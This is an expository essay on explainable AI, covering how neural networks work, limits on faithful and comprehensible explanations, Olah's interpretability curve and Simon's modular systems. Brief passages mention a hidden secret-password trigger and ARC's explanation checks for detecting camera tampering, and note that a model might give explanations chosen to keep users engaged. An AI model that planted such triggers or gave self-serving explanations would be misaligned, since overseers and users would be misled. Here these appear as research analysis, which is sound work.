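# Modular explanations and intermediate technologies for AI systems too complex to explain directly

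## What it means to explain an AI system to a person

An explanation of an AI system is an account, meant for a particular person, of why the system behaves as it does. Engineers have been building explanations into software since the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN included a component for explaining its advice (*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025). The research field is now called explainable AI. Its central difficulty is that a full account of a modern AI system would be far too long for anyone to read, while a short one leaves things out. One way to deal with this is to divide an explanation into parts that a person can understand one at a time. Another is to prepare people for a hard explanation with easier systems, tools and lessons.

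### How a neural network works

Most of the capable AI systems of today are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation made up of many small units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule replaces any negative sum with zero. For a unit with two inputs the whole operation is

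a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁, w₂ and b are the unit's parameters, and a is its activation. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is 0.5, inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5.5, while inputs of 1 and 3 give a sum of −0.5, which the rule turns into 0. The parameters stay fixed once training has ended; the activations change with every input. Units stand in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of parameters or more.

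An automated training process, not a person, sets these parameters. The designers choose the layout of the network, collect examples and choose a measure of error, such as how badly the network guesses the next word of a text. Training starts from random parameters. A procedure called gradient descent then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the error, shifts every parameter slightly in the better direction, and repeats this on further examples an enormous number of times. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that the people who run this procedure don't need to understand intelligence for it to work. The book's larger argument is contested, but this part of it just describes how training works.

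The designers know the layout and the procedure in full and can print out every parameter and activation, but they do not know what the numbers mean. The numbers are unlabeled, and a single unit may help to represent a cat in one combination of units and a chair in another, an example from the Astral Codex Ten post *The Story So Far*. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* calls this situation an anomaly, since progress in technology has usually gone together with progress in the underlying science. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, so it has a stake in the claim.

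### An output, the workings, the knowledge

Someone who asks for an explanation of an AI system may want to understand a single output, the system's internal workings, or the knowledge it has acquired. A good explanation of one can be useless for understanding another.

A loan applicant turned down by a program wants an explanation of that one decision. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) calls this local interpretability, and uses global interpretability for an explanation of the model as a whole. A common kind of local explanation, the counterfactual, identifies the inputs that would have had to differ for the applicant to get the loan. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, points out that the law requires decisions in some assessments to be explainable.

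An engineer who has to judge whether the same program will behave well on untried cases needs more than many such answers, because she has to know what happens between input and output. The word "global" can mislead here, because Wladawsky-Berger (2026) applies it to a model's behaviour across an entire dataset, which somebody could summarise accurately without looking inside the model.

A scientist may want to learn what the system has learned, rather than why it produced a particular output or how it works internally. AI systems have become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but Amodei notes that people often find the predicted patterns hard to understand and gain no biological insight from them. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) lists human insight among the reasons for wanting AI that people can understand, and gives the example of AlphaGo,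 whose play changed how people think about Go.

A 1977 chess program shows that a complete account of how a system works can leave out the knowledge people want from it. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a computer work backwards through the endgame of king and queen against king and rook, and stored the best move for each of some four million positions in a table. In *The Creative Computer*, written with Rory Johnston, Michie (1984) describes a conference in Toronto where two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played against the table. They had the queen and a winning position every time, but they could not win. The machine kept separating its king from its rook, which players of this ending learn never to do. The masters asked for the strategy behind this, and Thompson could only tell them that the move was in the table. His answer fully described the program's workings,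 since the program only looked up each position and played the stored move. But the masters wanted the knowledge expressed as goals, threats and plans, and nobody had put it into that form. Michie calls what was missing a "conceptual interface".

What a system has learned may also be less useful than it seems. Weld describes a model that predicts a pneumonia patient's risk of death by adding up 56 separate contributions, which doctors can inspect as graphs. One graph showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues checked the data and concluded that patients with asthma probably died less often because they got prompt and aggressive care for their lungs. The pattern in the records was real, but relying on it would be dangerous, because the model would underestimate the risk for an asthmatic who had not had such care. The graphs exposed the pattern,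 but only people who knew some medicine could judge whether to rely on it.

### Why a complete listing is not enough

Van Emden and Vellino remark in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that Thompson's table could be printed like a telephone directory. Anyone could then play the ending perfectly by looking up each position, but nobody would learn from the book why a move was good. By contrast, a person can understand the rules of chess in an afternoon but cannot work out the best move from them alone, because that means following far too many moves and replies. Michie calls the range in between, where a person can both understand a method and carry it out, the "human window".

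Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about neural networks. He writes that any network could in principle be converted into a large decision tree made only of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. The small unit described earlier already follows an "if" rule, passing on its sum if the sum is above zero and passing on zero otherwise. A network of such units therefore corresponds to a tree with a fork for each unit. The number of possible paths can double with each added unit, so thirty units allow up to about a billion. A patient reader could follow any one path by hand, comparing a weighted sum with zero at each fork, and reach the network's output without understanding any better why it was right.

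A human-friendly notation does not by itself make a system understandable. Bryson (2019) warns in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)* that systems written in rules or decision trees can grow too large to understand, and compares them to orchestral scores, because very few people can look at a score and know exactly how the music will sound.

Weld proposes a test for the understanding that these listings fail to give. A model is intelligible to a person to the degree that they can predict how changing an input will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* (2019) cites a similar, older idea from psychology, Philip Johnson-Laird's view that the core of understanding is a "working model" of the thing in one's mind. But the test should require the prediction to come from the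 person's own grasp of the system, not from running it again. Otherwise, the owner of the printed chess table could answer any what-if question by turning to another page.

People can have plenty of information about a system and still not understand it well enough to run it properly. In 1975 the Dutch steel company Hoogovens installed a highly automated rolling mill, and output fell. Michie reports that the operators did not fully understand the control programs, grew unsure of themselves, stood back and intervened too late. Michie also reports that productivity fell below that of mills with traditional controls. The consultants who investigated wanted displays that would help the operators understand the automation's decisions, not just show the state of the process.

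### Faithful and comprehensible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system does. It is comprehensible if a given person can follow and use it with the knowledge, memory and time they have. Yampolskiy gives an example of explanations that have only one of these properties. A lender's network uses a hundred facts about an applicant. A list of all hundred, with the network's weights, is faithful but of little use to the applicant. A note that names the one or two most important facts is clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 or so also affected the decision, which might have gone the other way without them.

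In a simplified example with invented numbers, the network adds up the contributions of 100 facts about the applicant, and a total above zero means approval. Her income adds 3, her repayment history adds 2, and the other 98 facts subtract 0.06 each, or 5.88 together. The total is −0.88, so the bank refuses the loan. An explanation that names only income and repayment history correctly identifies the two largest contributions, but would lead a reader to expect approval.

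Of the two failures, the clear but unfaithful explanation is probably worse, because people believe it. Weld cites psychological research in which merely being given an explanation for a claim made people think the claim more likely to be true, and in which people preferred a simple explanation to a compound one even when the compound one was more probable. Much of explainable AI is open to this risk because of how it is built. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a model and a separate algorithm that generates explanations about it, and nothing in this setup guarantees that the algorithm describes the model correctly. Weld proposes letting users question the explanation and dig further until they are satisfied, which should help, though a satisfied user can still be mistaken.

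Examining a model's mechanism directly brings the explanation somewhat closer to the model, but does not make it comprehensible. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) acknowledges that the features uncovered by the approach it favours are often too subtle or abstract to match any intuitive concept. Yampolskiy goes further and argues that some decisions of advanced systems have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. However, he requires 100 per cent accuracy, and in practice both accuracy and comprehensibility come in degrees. Leaving out a fact that barely affects the output makes an explanation only slightly less faithful and may make it much easier to follow.

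### Modules and intermediate technologies

One way to handle an explanation that is faithful but too big is to divide it into modules. A module is a part of a system or explanation that a person can understand largely on its own, because it has only a limited set of connections to the rest. A modular explanation consists of modules and an account of how they combine. The pneumonia model is almost a modular explanation already. A doctor can read the graph for age without looking at the graph for asthma, and the model combines the graphs by adding them up. Where two features interact, as age and cancer do in this model, an additional term covers the pair, and the doctor has to read it alongside the graph for age.

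Chess experts can do something comparable for Thompson's endgame. Van Emden and Vellino describe how an expert splits it into a sequence of smaller games, each with its own goal, and gives a few simple criteria for telling which game a position belongs to. A player cannot manage the smaller games if there are too many of them. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes a more general trade-off, in which simple components are easier to draw conclusions from, but an explanation may need more of them, and too many are hard to take in together.

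The account of how the parts combine is easy to neglect. In the study *Better Together* (2024), novices used a modular explanation of an AI system to work through a set of tasks. They found it hard to keep an overview of the material, and several relied on intuition instead of searching the explanation for the answer.

The other response is to change what people know before they get the hard explanation. Here, an intermediate technology means a simpler system, tool, concept or lesson that people can understand now and that makes something more complex understandable next. *The Story So Far* describes researchers looking for meaningful patterns in a simpler system, an artificially small network of 512 neurons. They used smaller AI systems as explaining tools to map those patterns.

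A staged lesson can be rough, but it counts as an intermediate technology only if it leads on to the fuller account. For example, a small child who asks where babies come from may be told that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together, or that the stork brings them. Yampolskiy uses both answers to make a more pessimistic point, as examples of what adults fall back on when the listener cannot follow the truth. But a later lesson on fertilisation and DNA can build on the first answer, while it has to replace the second.

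The term "intermediate technology" has no settled technical definition in AI research. Many readers will know it from the economist E. F. Schumacher, whom EBSCO's *Appropriate technology (AT) movement* credits with the concept. He meant tools that build on local skill in poorer countries instead of displacing it. Writers on AI who draw on Schumacher have stayed close to his concerns. Berry and Stockman (2024), in *Schumacher In The Age Of Generative AI*, apply his social theory of technology to generative AI, and Naked Capitalism (2025) presents his intermediate technology as a warning to a world enthralled by AI. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* is closer to the sense used here. It lays out the kinds of interpretability its author expects as a branching diagram of advances.

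Even when an explanation is divided into parts, its reader has to be prepared to understand them. Weld observes that users who are confused about what a model's terms mean will not understand the model or be able to ask meaningful what-if questions about it. The vertical axis of the pneumonia graphs measures log odds, a logarithmic way of expressing probability. Until someone teaches the doctor to read that scale, 56 separate graphs will help her little more than one large one.

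## The argument that AI systems will outgrow human explanation

The argument rests on three claims: more capable AI systems are more complex, a person can take in only a limited amount of information, and a faithful explanation of a complex system has to be about as complex as the system itself. If all three are true, then at some level of capability, any explanation a person can take in will be wrong about something.

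How much this matters depends on what the explanation gets wrong. The main dispute is whether growing complexity will force explanations to leave out only details or also what people most need to know.

### Explanation as lossy compression

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes an explanation of a prediction as a translation from the language of computation into the language of a practice such as medicine. Researchers have repeatedly found that too much information overwhelms users and defeats the purpose of explaining, so explanations have a size limit that models do not. If the form of the explanation stays the same while the model grows, the explanation has to compress more and more. This compression is lossy, so nobody can recover the original from the explanation. Pictures can convey more than text for the same effort, but Sarkar expects only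 modest gains from them.

A rough calculation shows how much larger a network can be than a written explanation of it. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If English prose is predictable enough for each character to carry only about one bit, an explanation of 1,000 words, or about 6,000 characters, holds about 6,000 bits. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 billion bits, about 1.3 million times as many. The ratio is still about 190,000 at seven bits per character, the figure used in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026).

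Suzuki and Wang also estimate that a person reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A billion-parameter model in a common 16-bit format would therefore take four years to read. Memory is far more limited. The record for memorising pi, set in 2015, is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

However, the 8 billion bits are only an upper bound on the network's complexity. Before training, a network's billion parameters are usually random numbers that a short program generated from a single starting number, so a page of code describes them all. Anyone can also double the size of a network without changing its behaviour, by adding units and multiplying their outputs by zero. Sarkar cites the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network does well because it probably contains, by luck, a much smaller network that could match it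 if trained alone. If this is right, many of the trained network's 8 billion bits have little to do with what it does.

A model's training data presents a similar problem of size. Sarkar calculates that one person spending 30 seconds on each picture would need over 40 years of working days to check the labels of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image recognition. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the text used to train the language model GPT-3. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its data to explaining the course of a river from the motion of the water while ignoring the valley.

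### Whether capability brings complexity

The main evidence that capability brings complexity is that larger models have generally performed better, but this might only show that large networks are easier to train well. In principle, an extremely capable system can have a short description. A program that contains the rules of chess and searches every possible line of play would never miss a win, and it would fit on a few pages, but it would take impossibly long to choose a move. Practical systems have to answer quickly, so they store much of what they need in their parameters. The complexity comes from combining high capability with limited computing time.

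Suzuki and Wang try to connect performance with the length of explanations directly. Let x be a question, y the right answer, and Q(y|x) the probability that the AI system gives that answer. Let |e| be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation for this question, from which somebody could calculate the probability of every possible answer. Finally, let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that

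−log₂ Q(y|x) + |e| ≥ C(y|x)

The reason is that the explanation can serve as part of a program for producing the answer. It supplies the probabilities, and a further −log₂ Q(y|x) bits are enough to pick out the right answer. Together these make a program that turns x into y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program.

If the shortest program for an answer has 3,000 bits, a mediocre system that gives the answer a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ needs a faithful explanation of at least 2,500 bits. For an excellent system that is almost certain to give the answer, the minimum rises to nearly 3,000 bits. Suzuki and Wang conclude that complex surroundings, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all hold at once, and that complete faithfulness is usually the one to give up.

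The inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A program can always produce an answer by printing it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of the answer, and neither is the guaranteed minimum length of the explanation. In the example, that minimum is about 500 words of ordinary English, which anyone can read. For a loan decision, where the answer is yes or no, it is about one bit. A faithful explanation may in fact be far longer, but the inequality does not prove this. Suzuki and Wang also accept that nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment. They hypothesize that language is complex in the required sense, on the grounds that nobody managed to generate text well before large language models.

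### What an exact explanation must contain

A simpler result concerns the whole system. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives f's output for every input. It depends on the function, not on the network that computes it, so adding useless units to the network doesn't change it. Switching to another programming language changes it by at most a fixed amount.

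Let f be the function that an AI system computes, and let g be an explanation precise enough to predict an output for every input. Let K(f) and K(g) be the lengths of the shortest programs that compute them. If g always agrees with f, any program for g also computes f, so K(f) ≤ K(g). Therefore, if K(g) is smaller than K(f), the explanation must predict the wrong output for at least one input. Rao (2025) calls this the Complexity Gap Theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability*.

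The theorem guarantees only one error, which may not matter. For example, a system might read strings of 1,000 binary digits and report whether the number of ones is even, but give the wrong answer for one arbitrary string. An exact description has to identify that string, which takes about 1,000 bits. The explanation "it checks whether the number of ones is even" is much shorter and correctly predicts the output for the other roughly 10³⁰¹ strings. But if somebody planted the exception as a secret password, it may be the most important fact about the system.

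Some functions have no short explanation that is even roughly right. One example is a table with a random yes or no for each of the roughly one million strings of 20 binary digits. Guessing gets about half the entries right. Rao shows by a counting argument that there are too few short explanations for any to match such a table well by luck. An explanation shorter than about 180,000 bits will almost certainly get at least a quarter of the entries wrong. Rao claims the same for explanations nearly as long as the table, but the counting argument does not support that.

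Nobody can predict new entries in a random table from the old ones, but a trained network that does well on new inputs must have found some regularity, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, base their case for looking inside networks partly on this point.

A system with many inputs can also have a short explanation. Rao describes a general method for functions whose outputs change gradually, which divides each input's range into intervals and records one output for each combination. With ten intervals per input, two inputs give 100 combinations, and a hundred inputs give 10¹⁰⁰. But these counts apply only to this method. If a lender's system simply adds up 100 contributions, each proportional to one fact about the applicant, a list of 100 numbers describes it exactly.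 Rao also states a lower limit on the length of an explanation for every gradually changing function. This cannot be right, because a function that always gives the same output needs almost no explanation.

A short exact description may also be useless to a person. A small program containing the rules of chess can work backwards to regenerate all four million entries of Thompson's endgame table, but the masters in Toronto could not have learned from reading it why the machine separated its king from its rook. Kolmogorov complexity does not include the work of getting from the program to its consequences. As a measure of what people can understand, it overstates the difficulty when a simple approximation would be enough, and understates it when the program is short but takes a long time to run.

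Yampolskiy uses a similar argument to defend his view that some decisions have no exact explanation that people can follow. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no lossless method can shorten all of them. Yampolskiy encodes a decision, along with the data and model behind it, as one of these strings, and infers that some decisions have no shorter exact explanation. The count proves that some strings can't be shortened, but not that any real system's decisions are among them.

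Yampolskiy considers limiting the AI system to decisions it can explain. He rejects this because the system would then pass over better decisions, and that could itself be unsafe. This is a real drawback, but a court or a hospital might reasonably accept it for some decisions.

He also argues that some ideas demand more intelligence than any person has, however long the explanation. He compares the gap between people and a superintelligent system to the one between small children and adults, and thinks it may be larger. The argument is mostly an analogy, and children, unlike adults, are still developing the abilities they lack. But the analogy does illustrate that even a short explanation can fail if the person doesn't have the concepts it uses, a problem that counting bits leaves out.

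### Olah's curve

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has a theory about how the concepts inside AI systems change as the systems improve. Evan Hubinger presented it in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. The theory takes the form of a curve relating a model's strength to how interpretable it is.

The curve starts high because the simplest models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, each input has one coefficient that shows how much it contributes. The curve falls as models become more complicated. Olah thinks this is because these models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that only roughly correspond to anything real. Stronger models can represent the proper concepts, and the curve rises again. Olah found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier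 to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expects the curve to keep rising until models reach around human level, then fall again as their concepts remain crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

This claim is about the quality of the concepts, not their number. Olah does not expect explanations to be short. He imagines researchers translating a network back into readable program code, which might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A faithful explanation of that size could still be comprehensible in the way large software is, with engineers understanding the parts they work on.

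The part of the curve around human level also depends on the field. A model can be far better than people at predicting protein structures but worse at planning a day's work, so its concepts may be alien in one field and confused in another. A separate curve for each field would probably fit better than a single one.

### Whether larger models are harder to interpret

Most of the evidence does not cover the second fall, but researchers have tested earlier parts of the curve. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports an experiment on nine image-recognition networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. The researchers measured how interpretable individual units were, using more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people recruited online, and found that larger scale alone brought no improvement. The smallest network was GoogLeNet, also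 called InceptionV1, so the experiment began where Olah's example ended and did not find the rise he expected. However, the networks were all fairly small, and the experiment looked only at single units. A concept spread over many units might be clear even when each unit is not.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), a more recent comparison of six language models, suggests that design matters more than size. It examines three types of circuit and the attention heads they occupy, which are the components that let a language model draw on information from earlier in a text. In some of the models, groups of heads share part of their calculations, which reduces the computing resources needed to run the models. Circuits in these models typically occupied only one or two heads, stayed the same for different inputs, and failed cleanly when those heads were disabled. In models of similar size with fully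 separate heads, the circuits were spread out and changed with the input. Six models are a small sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply become harder to explain as they grow.

In another 2026 study, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, larger models did better on measures of interpretability, but they were built with an added component meant to keep their internal concepts understandable to people. All four measures improved as the researchers increased the computing power used for training about a thousandfold. The researchers then used the trend to project results for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their projection of its prediction error was close, but for interpretability they claim only that the projected bounds stay within the measures' natural ranges, which is a much weaker test. They also defined the measures themselves, so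 it remains open whether people would find the larger models easier to understand.

Ordinary models may also become harder to explain as they grow. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives several reasons to expect this in models with more than 70 billion parameters. Components can work together in more ways, so researchers can no longer examine attention heads one by one. Larger models may also pack more features into overlapping patterns of activity, which makes the features harder to separate. And a single word of output may depend on many heads across many layers, so that no small group of heads accounts for it. These reasons are arguments rather than measurements, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says the field's central open question is whether methods that work on small systems and narrow behaviours can also work on the most capable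 models.

### Whether people can learn alien concepts

The second fall of Olah's curve would be less worrying if it meant only that concepts become harder to learn. Many concepts seem alien to people who have not learned them. The doctor reading the pneumonia graphs could make little of log odds until someone taught her the scale, and then she could use them to compare patients. A concept from an AI system might take months to learn and be very useful to anyone who learned it. If a system used thousands of such concepts, no single person would have time to learn them all, but specialists might divide them up as they already divide up medicine.

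Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate the cases using two sets, the concepts a machine uses (C_M) and the concepts people have (C_H). Machine-unique concepts are in C_M but not in C_H. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. The rest, which they call alien concepts, cannot be translated into human terms. If alien concepts are numerous, or matter greatly to what the system does, attempts to explain it to people will reach a limit that better tools cannot remove.

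Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that AI systems will not outgrow human explanation. In the strong version, people can understand everything that is important for an AI system's behaviour, given enough time and help from good explanations, notes and other tools. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to systems within a certain "explanatory complexity class", which nobody has defined yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments that the conjecture is true. They claim that research on the inner workings of AI depends on at least the weak version, and that researchers should reconsider what they work on if someone disproves it.

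Optimists compare the conjecture to the well-known fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough memory and time. The comparison gives the conjecture little support by itself. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also imitate any computer, but as with the giant decision tree of "if" statements, they can carry out every step without understanding anything. Optimists would need to show a similar result for understanding, and nobody has worked out what that would mean.

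Another problem with the weak version is that "most" of a system's behaviour may not include the part that matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by how much of the variation in behaviour an explanation accounts for. On that measure, the explanation of the system with the secret password would score almost perfectly.

### Explanations that no person reads

Hubinger thinks the second fall may only reflect the assumption that an unaided person interprets the system. With an amplified overseer, a person assisted by AI systems, the curve might keep rising or at least stay level. The assistants could examine the system and select the 1,000 words most relevant to the overseer's question. But the overseer would still receive only 1,000 words at a time and would have to trust the assistants' selection. This need for trust is the main difficulty with using AI systems to explain other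 AI systems.

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has explored an approach that does not require a person to read the explanation. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* he asks whether a computer could find explanations about as efficiently as it finds the models. He uses the example of a model that predicts what a camera will record and often predicts a smiling human face. Usually this is because it predicts that a person will be standing there, but it might also be because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera and show it a picture. A sufficiently specific explanation would distinguish these cases.

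For a model the size of GPT-3, Christiano considers explanations with up to 175 billion parameters. He says an explanation that size is much too large for a person to understand, but it is no larger than the model, which training does find. If the explanation is never larger than the model, a computer could perhaps search for both at once, making a small change to the explanation whenever training makes a small change to the model.

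However, an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. Christiano's counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on their neighbours. The rules take up perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation of a regularity in the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. In one case, the regularity comes from gliders, small patterns that move across the grid. Christiano suggests that a computer could find them by searching for patterns. Gliders can only produce a noticeable regularity if they often form by chance, so a search that takes as much effort as running the game should come across them. He finds it plausible that finding an explanation never takes more effort than finding and running the model, but when he wrote, he had neither a strong argument for this nor a clear counterexample.

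Such an explanation would be useful because a computer could check new cases against it. If the model predicted a face for a reason the usual explanation did not cover, the check would fail and raise an alarm. The people in charge would learn that something unusual was happening, but not what. This could be valuable for safety, but it would not help a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, or a biologist who hopes to learn from the model.

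### When an incomplete explanation is enough

Sarkar answers the problem of compression by arguing that people manage well with incomplete explanations of each other. Nobody can inspect another person's neurons or even their own, but an employee who arrives late can say that the bus was cancelled and she had to walk, and her employer doesn't need to know anything about her psychology. Drawing on work by the computer scientist Tim Miller, Sarkar notes that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The explainer selects a few of the countless causes, guided by what the listener already believes. The employer wants to know why she was late instead of on time, and the cancelled bus is enough to explain that.

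On this view, an explanation of an AI system only has to answer the question somebody is asking, however large the system is, which makes the ratio of 1.3 million much less alarming. But the same "why" can call for different answers. A mother who asks her son why he ate his brother's dessert wants a justification, so "because I was hungry" doesn't answer her question. Sarkar suggests that users of very large models may therefore need new ways to specify which part of the possible explanation they want.

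The comparison with people has limits. The employer knows what buses are and what people usually do when one doesn't come, and she can check whether this one ran. She may have no comparable knowledge of an AI system, especially one that uses concepts she has never come across. Sarkar himself warns that explanations can serve the explainer's ends, and that a model might learn to give whatever explanations keep users engaged.

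Sarkar also points out that people use most technology for mundane work where errors do little harm, and that even a wrong theory can be useful. For centuries, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets accurately with a system that put the Earth at the centre. How accurate an explanation has to be depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a system, while guarantees about its behaviour may require a much more precise one. For example, an engineer who has to rule out a secret password needs an explanation that covers more than typical inputs.

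## How an explanation can be divided into modules

People learn very large systems one part at a time. An aircraft mechanic can learn the fuel system without studying the brakes. This works only if each part behaves in much the same way whatever the rest of the system is doing, which is truer of some systems than others.

### Parts that barely affect each other

The standard account of such systems is *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962). Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong, while those between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. The walls between the rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within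 each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

Suppose two rooms each have two cubicles of equal size. The cubicles start at 10 and 20 degrees in one room and at 24 and 30 in the other. The rooms first settle at about 15 and 27 degrees, and the building eventually settles at 21. Someone can predict the first room's 15 degrees from the temperatures inside that room alone, and can predict how the two rooms then approach each other from one temperature per room. More generally, Simon says that each part behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

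The links between cubicles can go into a table, where the entry rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The entry is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours separated by a wall between rooms, and zero for cubicles that do not touch. If the table lists the cubicles room by room, the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is at most a small number ε. If ε were 0, the rooms would be completely separate, and the approximation gets worse as ε grows.

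The choice of ε also determines what counts as a module. Simon notes that covalent bonds inside a molecule have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds about 10. A chemist who ignores everything weaker than a covalent bond gets single molecules as modules, while one who also counts hydrogen bonds gets clusters of molecules.

Near-decomposability greatly reduces the number of possible interactions a person has to consider. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact. If the parts form ten groups of ten, and each group affects the others only as a unit, that leaves 450 pairs of parts within groups and 45 pairs of groups, or 495 in total.

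It also helps if people can check each module separately. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who can only test complete combinations will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, she will need only about 500. Similarly, a reader who can test her understanding of each module will find a mistake in the module where she made it, instead of discovering only at the end that something is wrong.

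### Interfaces and levels

Once the cubicles within each room have reached the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Each room's temperature is then its interface, the limited information through which a part affects the rest. Software engineers design interfaces deliberately. A programmer who uses a sorting routine has to know that it takes a list and returns it in order, but not how it sorts the list. Mathematicians similarly rely on a lemma without repeating its proof.

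With good interfaces, an explanation can have several levels. For a lender's network, the top level might show that the applicant's ability to repay counted in her favor and her existing debts counted against her. A lower level could list the forty facts that make up "ability to repay", for readers who want them. The top level can safely omit these facts as long as the rest of the network uses only the combined result. But if the network also uses one of them elsewhere, the top level is unfaithful, and readers can't tell this from the top level alone.

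Simon describes a similar loss in drawings. Most people draw a face by starting with the outline, adding the eyes, nose and mouth, and then filling in the details of each. This arrangement has no place for relations between details of different features, so those relations tend to get lost. He considers this loss a main difference between an untrained person's drawing and a trained artist's.

Levels make an explanation much shorter if the same modules recur. Simon describes a square of 64 letters, eight rows of eight, made up of only four different two-by-two blocks. He names the four blocks, then names two larger blocks made from them, and can then describe the whole square with 35 symbols.

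However, the short description takes more work to use. Someone who wants the fifth letter of the third row can find it directly in the full square, but with the short description they have to look up which large block covers that position, then which small block, and then which letter.

### Adding up evidence

An explanation of a single prediction can treat groups of inputs as separate pieces of evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* does this using the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly evidence e favours one answer, h, over an alternative, h′. The statistician I. J. Good popularised this measure.

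The odds of h against h′ are the probability of h divided by the probability of h′. The likelihood ratio of the evidence is P(e|h)/P(e|h′), which is how many times more probable the evidence is if h is true than if h′ is. Bayes' rule says that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log [P(h|e)/P(h′|e)] = log [P(h)/P(h′)] + log [P(e|h)/P(e|h′)]

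The last term is the weight of evidence. If the evidence comes in several groups, each group contributes a term of its own.

Suppose a program has to decide whether a patient has flu or a cold. Colds are four times as common, so the prior odds of flu are 1 to 4. The patient's temperature is six times as probable with flu as with a cold, her aches are twice as probable, and her runny nose is half as probable. For now, we assume that the three symptoms are independent once the illness is known.

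| | Odds or likelihood ratio | Logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| Temperature | 6 | +2.58 |
| Aches | 2 | +1.00 |
| Runny nose | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| Result | 1.5 | +0.58 |

Odds of 1.5 mean a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. A reader can see that flu started out as the less likely illness, that the temperature more than made up for this, and that the other two symptoms cancelled each other out. A separate line for the prior odds is useful because people, including experts, often neglect how common something was to begin with.

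Things get harder when the groups depend on each other. Suppose a nurse takes the patient's temperature twice. The second reading tells the program almost nothing new, but if it counts the factor of 6 again, the odds rise to 9 and the probability to 0.9. The exact method avoids this by calculating each group's weight given all the earlier groups:

log [P(e₂|e₁, h)/P(e₂|e₁, h′)]

The total is then correct, but a reader can no longer interpret the second weight without knowing what came before it. If these conditional probabilities are unavailable, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* suggests the "naive Bayes" shortcut, which leaves out the earlier groups. This treats the modules as independent, whether or not they are in the system.

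When a model does not provide the probabilities, the method has to estimate them by fitting a separate model to its predictions. The researchers found that they could estimate the weights accurately from a limited number of samples, but they tested this on a system that treats its inputs as independent. The result is therefore only weak evidence about systems whose inputs depend on each other.

### When each part alone says nothing

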